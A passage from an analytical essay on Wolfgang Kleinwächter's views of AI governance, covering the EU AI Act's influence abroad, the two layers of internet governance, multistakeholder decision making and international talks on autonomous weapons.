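Similar laws can also have a common source. Kleinwächter wrote in the 2026 Outlook on CircleID that the AI principles the OECD developed and the G20 adopted in 2019 set the standard for later debates, including the one on the AI Act. South Korea belongs to both organisations, so its lawmakers could have reached some of the same ideas without copying the EU.

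Experimentalist governance explains the Act's influence abroad better than the Brussels effect does, as Crum (2025) concludes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. Under this model, governments try different answers to a shared problem, compare the results and revise their rules, so the Act is one approach among several. This fits South Korea, which left out the bans, and Brazil, whose senators added rights. It also fits the EU, which revised its own law before the main high-risk rules had started to apply.

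Kleinwächter suggested in the 2023 Outlook on CircleID that lawmakers could "copy and paste from their neighbours" and that members of parliament could use their meetings at the IGF to compare what had worked.

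## How does an EU law fit his picture of AI governance by many actors?

Kleinwächter wants governments, companies, civil society and technical experts to govern AI together, but the EU's institutions adopted the AI Act on their own authority. He doesn't discuss any conflict between his model and the Act, and there need not be one. The Tunis Agenda leaves authority over public policy with states, so a binding law can fit his model if the other groups have a real part in making it. It is less clear that a model built for the internet suits AI.

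### The two layers

In the 2022 Outlook on CircleID, Kleinwächter divided internet governance into a technical and a political part. The technical part covers domain names, IP addresses (the numbers that identify connected devices) and the root servers at the top of the domain name system. He compared these resources to air, which can be clean or polluted but is never American or Chinese, and warned that dragging them into geopolitical conflicts would pollute them. The political part covers what people do with the network. A German court can decide whether a German website is libellous without interfering with the domain name system, and ICANN doesn't need a view on the question to keep domain names working.

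He traces the division to the Tunis Agenda, which he says distinguishes the "development" of the internet from its "use". By the 2010s, people were calling the two layers governance "of" and "on" the internet. The Agenda's definition covers the internet's "evolution and use" in a single sentence. The division of labour comes from other paragraphs, in which governments claimed authority over public policy but agreed to stay out of day-to-day technical matters.

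In the 2024 Outlook on CircleID, he argued that this definition already covered AI. It includes public policy as well as technical management, so he saw no need for separate terms such as "AI governance", which he feared would lead to "definition wars". He thought the same multistakeholder principles should apply to AI as to domain names.

He has since changed his mind about the term, though not about the principles. In April 2026 he told the UN, in a statement that appears in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, that AI governance had no agreed definition and that the UN's new scientific panel should propose one. He had been one of the 40 members of the working group that drafted the definition of internet governance, and he thought its main elements still held: all groups take part, share decisions, and consider technical and political questions together. But he saw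 two differences between AI and the internet. He thought the risks of AI were political as well as technical, so AI needed a risk-based approach and "rules, much more than Internet Governance". He also thought AI systems could act with far more autonomy than the internet's servers and registries, which always had an institution behind them.

### Which layer does the AI Act belong to?

Kleinwächter doesn't say how the Act fits. In the 2026 article, he lists it among existing norms on AI, misdating it to 2025, but doesn't place it or any other regional law in a layer. One can infer that it belongs mostly to governance "on", since it is public policy and its four risk categories depend mainly on use. His call for a risk-based approach also matches the Act's method, but he illustrates it with computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI regulation to rules requiring cars to have brakes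 and steering wheels.

Much of the Act governs how companies build AI systems, just as rules about brakes govern how manufacturers build cars. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must check the quality of its training data and design the system so that a person can oversee it. It must do both during development, before an employer uses the product.

The rules for general-purpose models cross the line more clearly because they apply to the models themselves, including how developers test the most capable ones. The closest internet equivalent would be a law dictating how engineers test a new protocol, which Kleinwächter would presumably resist.

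Sabbah and Uziel (2026), two officials at Israel's National Digital Agency, also find in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* that the Act spans more than one layer. They divide AI into infrastructure (such as chips and data centres), a logical layer (models and software) and a social layer (applications and their use). They put the Act's high-risk rules mainly in the social layer and its transparency rules for models in the logical layer. They add that a rule about fair outcomes may force a developer to change a model's training data, so regulating one layer can alter another.

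The analogy is weakest on the neutral technical core. Domain names need central coordination because each name must lead to one place. If two organisations could both assign denic.de, an email might reach the wrong company. AI models don't need this coordination, since OpenAI and Mistral can each train a working model without asking the other. Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and longtime ICANN participant, adds a political difference in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. The internet's pioneers aspired to "one world, one Internet", but hardly anyone wants a single global AI. Most governments want more choice, and many see having their own AI as a way to protect their language and culture.

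Some technical parts of AI are shared. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, is closer to an internet standard than any model is, and Kleinwächter's comparison with air might hold for it. But Sabbah and Uziel note that a few companies' proprietary models dominate the logical layer. A company's choices about what its model refuses to do are hardly neutral. The United States and China also compete openly over chips.

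Kleinwächter described this objection in his second-quarter 2026 report for DENIC. He attributed it to a camp from business and computer science that thinks data and algorithms are nothing like the domain name system and can't be coordinated globally. The other camp, from the internet community, wants to build on existing principles, and his own advice not to "reinvent the wheel" puts him there. He doesn't rebut the point about domain names. He may not need to if he only wants to carry over the internet's procedures, but then the two layers don't much help a lawmaker decide which questions about AI to leave to engineers.

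### The Act among other AI agreements

In the same report, Kleinwächter counted seven "discussion platforms" for AI with few links between them, including the OECD's partnership, the G7's Hiroshima process, the UN bodies and a papal encyclical. The Act is not on the list, but some of these bodies have produced texts that overlap with it. The table compares these texts, along with the Council of Europe's convention.

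| Agreement or body | Content | Binding? | Connection with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019), which the G20 supported | Five broad principles, including human rights, transparency, safety and accountability | No | Kleinwächter says they played a "key role" in its drafting |
| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | Eleven guidelines and a code of conduct for AI developers, with regular reports | No | Overlaps with the rules for general-purpose models |
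| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for those that ratify it | The EU signed it and can use the Act to carry out much of it |
| UN panel and dialogue (both began work in 2026) | A yearly scientific report and a yearly meeting to discuss it | No | No legal connection |

The Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's wording, which supports Kleinwächter's view of the OECD's influence. But the OECD's AI principles are too broad to explain the rest of the law. A commitment to accountability, for example, doesn't entail requiring a CE mark. The Commission also had its own expert group, which published ethics guidelines a month before the OECD adopted its principles.

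Kleinwächter cites a Brookings Institution analysis that found some important developers don't feel obliged to report under the Hiroshima code because it is voluntary. The Act avoids this weakness by letting the Commission demand information from a model's provider and fine it. The Council of Europe's convention is binding but reaches companies only through states, each of which can either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means.

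The UN bodies cannot make rules. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and governments and others discussed it in Geneva the following week. The United States had voted against the appointment of the panel's members and rejects the dialogue.

### An ICANN for AI?

In the 2024 Outlook, while the UN was still deciding what kind of AI body to create, Kleinwächter asked whether "something like an ICANN" would make sense. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had suggested modelling it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Von der Leyen preferred the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research and leaves decisions to governments. Both are intergovernmental, as were most of the more than twenty models that a UN expert group had examined. Kleinwächter wanted the UN to take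 inspiration from bodies in which companies, engineers and users also have a say.

He gave no details, and it is unclear where such a body would get its authority. ICANN can set terms for a company that wants to run a new domain ending because the addresses wouldn't work for ordinary users without an entry in the root. An AI company needs nothing comparable from a central organisation. Mok makes a similar point about money, noting that domain name fees help pay for ICANN's open meetings and training. He concludes that ICANN cannot be the model, though he thinks AI governance should learn from how ICANN shares power. A reply to Mok, summarised in CircleID's *Featured Blogs*, is harsher about ICANN and treats more than a dozen formal disputes over its accountability as a warning.

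The UN modelled its AI panel on the climate body. In his 2026 statement, Kleinwächter made the much smaller proposal that the panel and the Internet Governance Forum's advisory group each appoint a liaison to the other to avoid duplicating work.

### Military AI

Kleinwächter pointed out in the 2024 Outlook that both the Act and the Council of Europe's convention "have excluded the military aspect". The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the convention leaves out national defence. These gaps were deliberate, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the Council of Europe's founding statute keeps defence off its agenda. The Act's exemption depends on use, so facial recognition software built for an army comes under the law if a police force adopts it for criminal investigations.

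He wants people to keep control of life-and-death decisions. In his 2026 statement, he gave the example of a weapon that identifies someone by facial recognition and decides by itself to kill them, and insisted on "a human in the loop". He had also signed the Potsdam Call, which he published in CircleID's *Learning from History* (2025). Its 34 signatories asked world leaders to keep such decisions in human hands and to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons, as rival powers did for other arms in the 1960s and 1970s.

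Kleinwächter's 2026 Outlook on CircleID describes a two-tier approach that negotiators in Geneva have been working on. States would prohibit weapons that are out of human control and apply the laws of war to the rest. He acknowledged in 2022 that any limits would be hard to check, because inspectors can count tanks but can hardly control lines of code.

Progress towards an agreement on autonomous weapons has been slow. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible agreement but left open whether it would be binding, according to a UN transcript (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted broad support for a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But at their November conference, the 128 states that belong to the relevant weapons convention could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports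 in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

### Shared decisions and binding law

One objection to Kleinwächter's faith in open forums is that discussion doesn't compel anyone to act. International law is having the most immediate effects on internet governance, according to CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026), which gives the UN's cybercrime convention as the example. In his 2026 Outlook, Kleinwächter quotes the international lawyer Joanna Kulesza, who sees authority shifting towards security alliances, criminal law and enforcement while the multistakeholder institutions continue to operate alongside them.

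He accepts that governments will play a bigger role, but argues that everyone else must too, through "shared decision making". He points to the 13 São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which explain how to put multistakeholder cooperation into practice. About 1,000 people adopted them by acclamation at a conference in April 2024. In DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in April 2024* (2024), he expected them to become a yardstick for how open a process is, even a negotiation between governments. UN member states "took note" of them in December 2025, which doesn't commit anyone to using them.

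This answers part of the objection, because the guidelines concern how people make a rule, and a rule made with wide participation can still be binding. But the guidelines don't settle who decides when the participants disagree. The Tunis Agenda gives states that power on public policy. The EU has a good reason to follow this approach, since voters can remove the politicians who adopted the AI Act but not a company that helps to write the rules.

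Participants may also disagree about what the rules are for. Komaitis (2026) argues in *The Internet Had a North Star* that the internet's builders shared the aim of connecting networks, whereas governments have no common aim for AI. He also found that governments at the UN's first AI dialogue consulted companies and civil society without sharing power with them, a practice Kleinwächter criticises elsewhere.

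The Act does moderately well by Kleinwächter's standard. Outside groups helped with the code of practice, and the law provides for an advisory forum that includes industry, civil society and academia. But only member states vote on the AI Board. In his July–August 2026 report for DENIC, Kleinwächter didn't ask how much say anyone else has on the Board. He did note that China's new AI organisation has no role for non-state representatives and that a new UN-backed commission on AI has no members from civil society.
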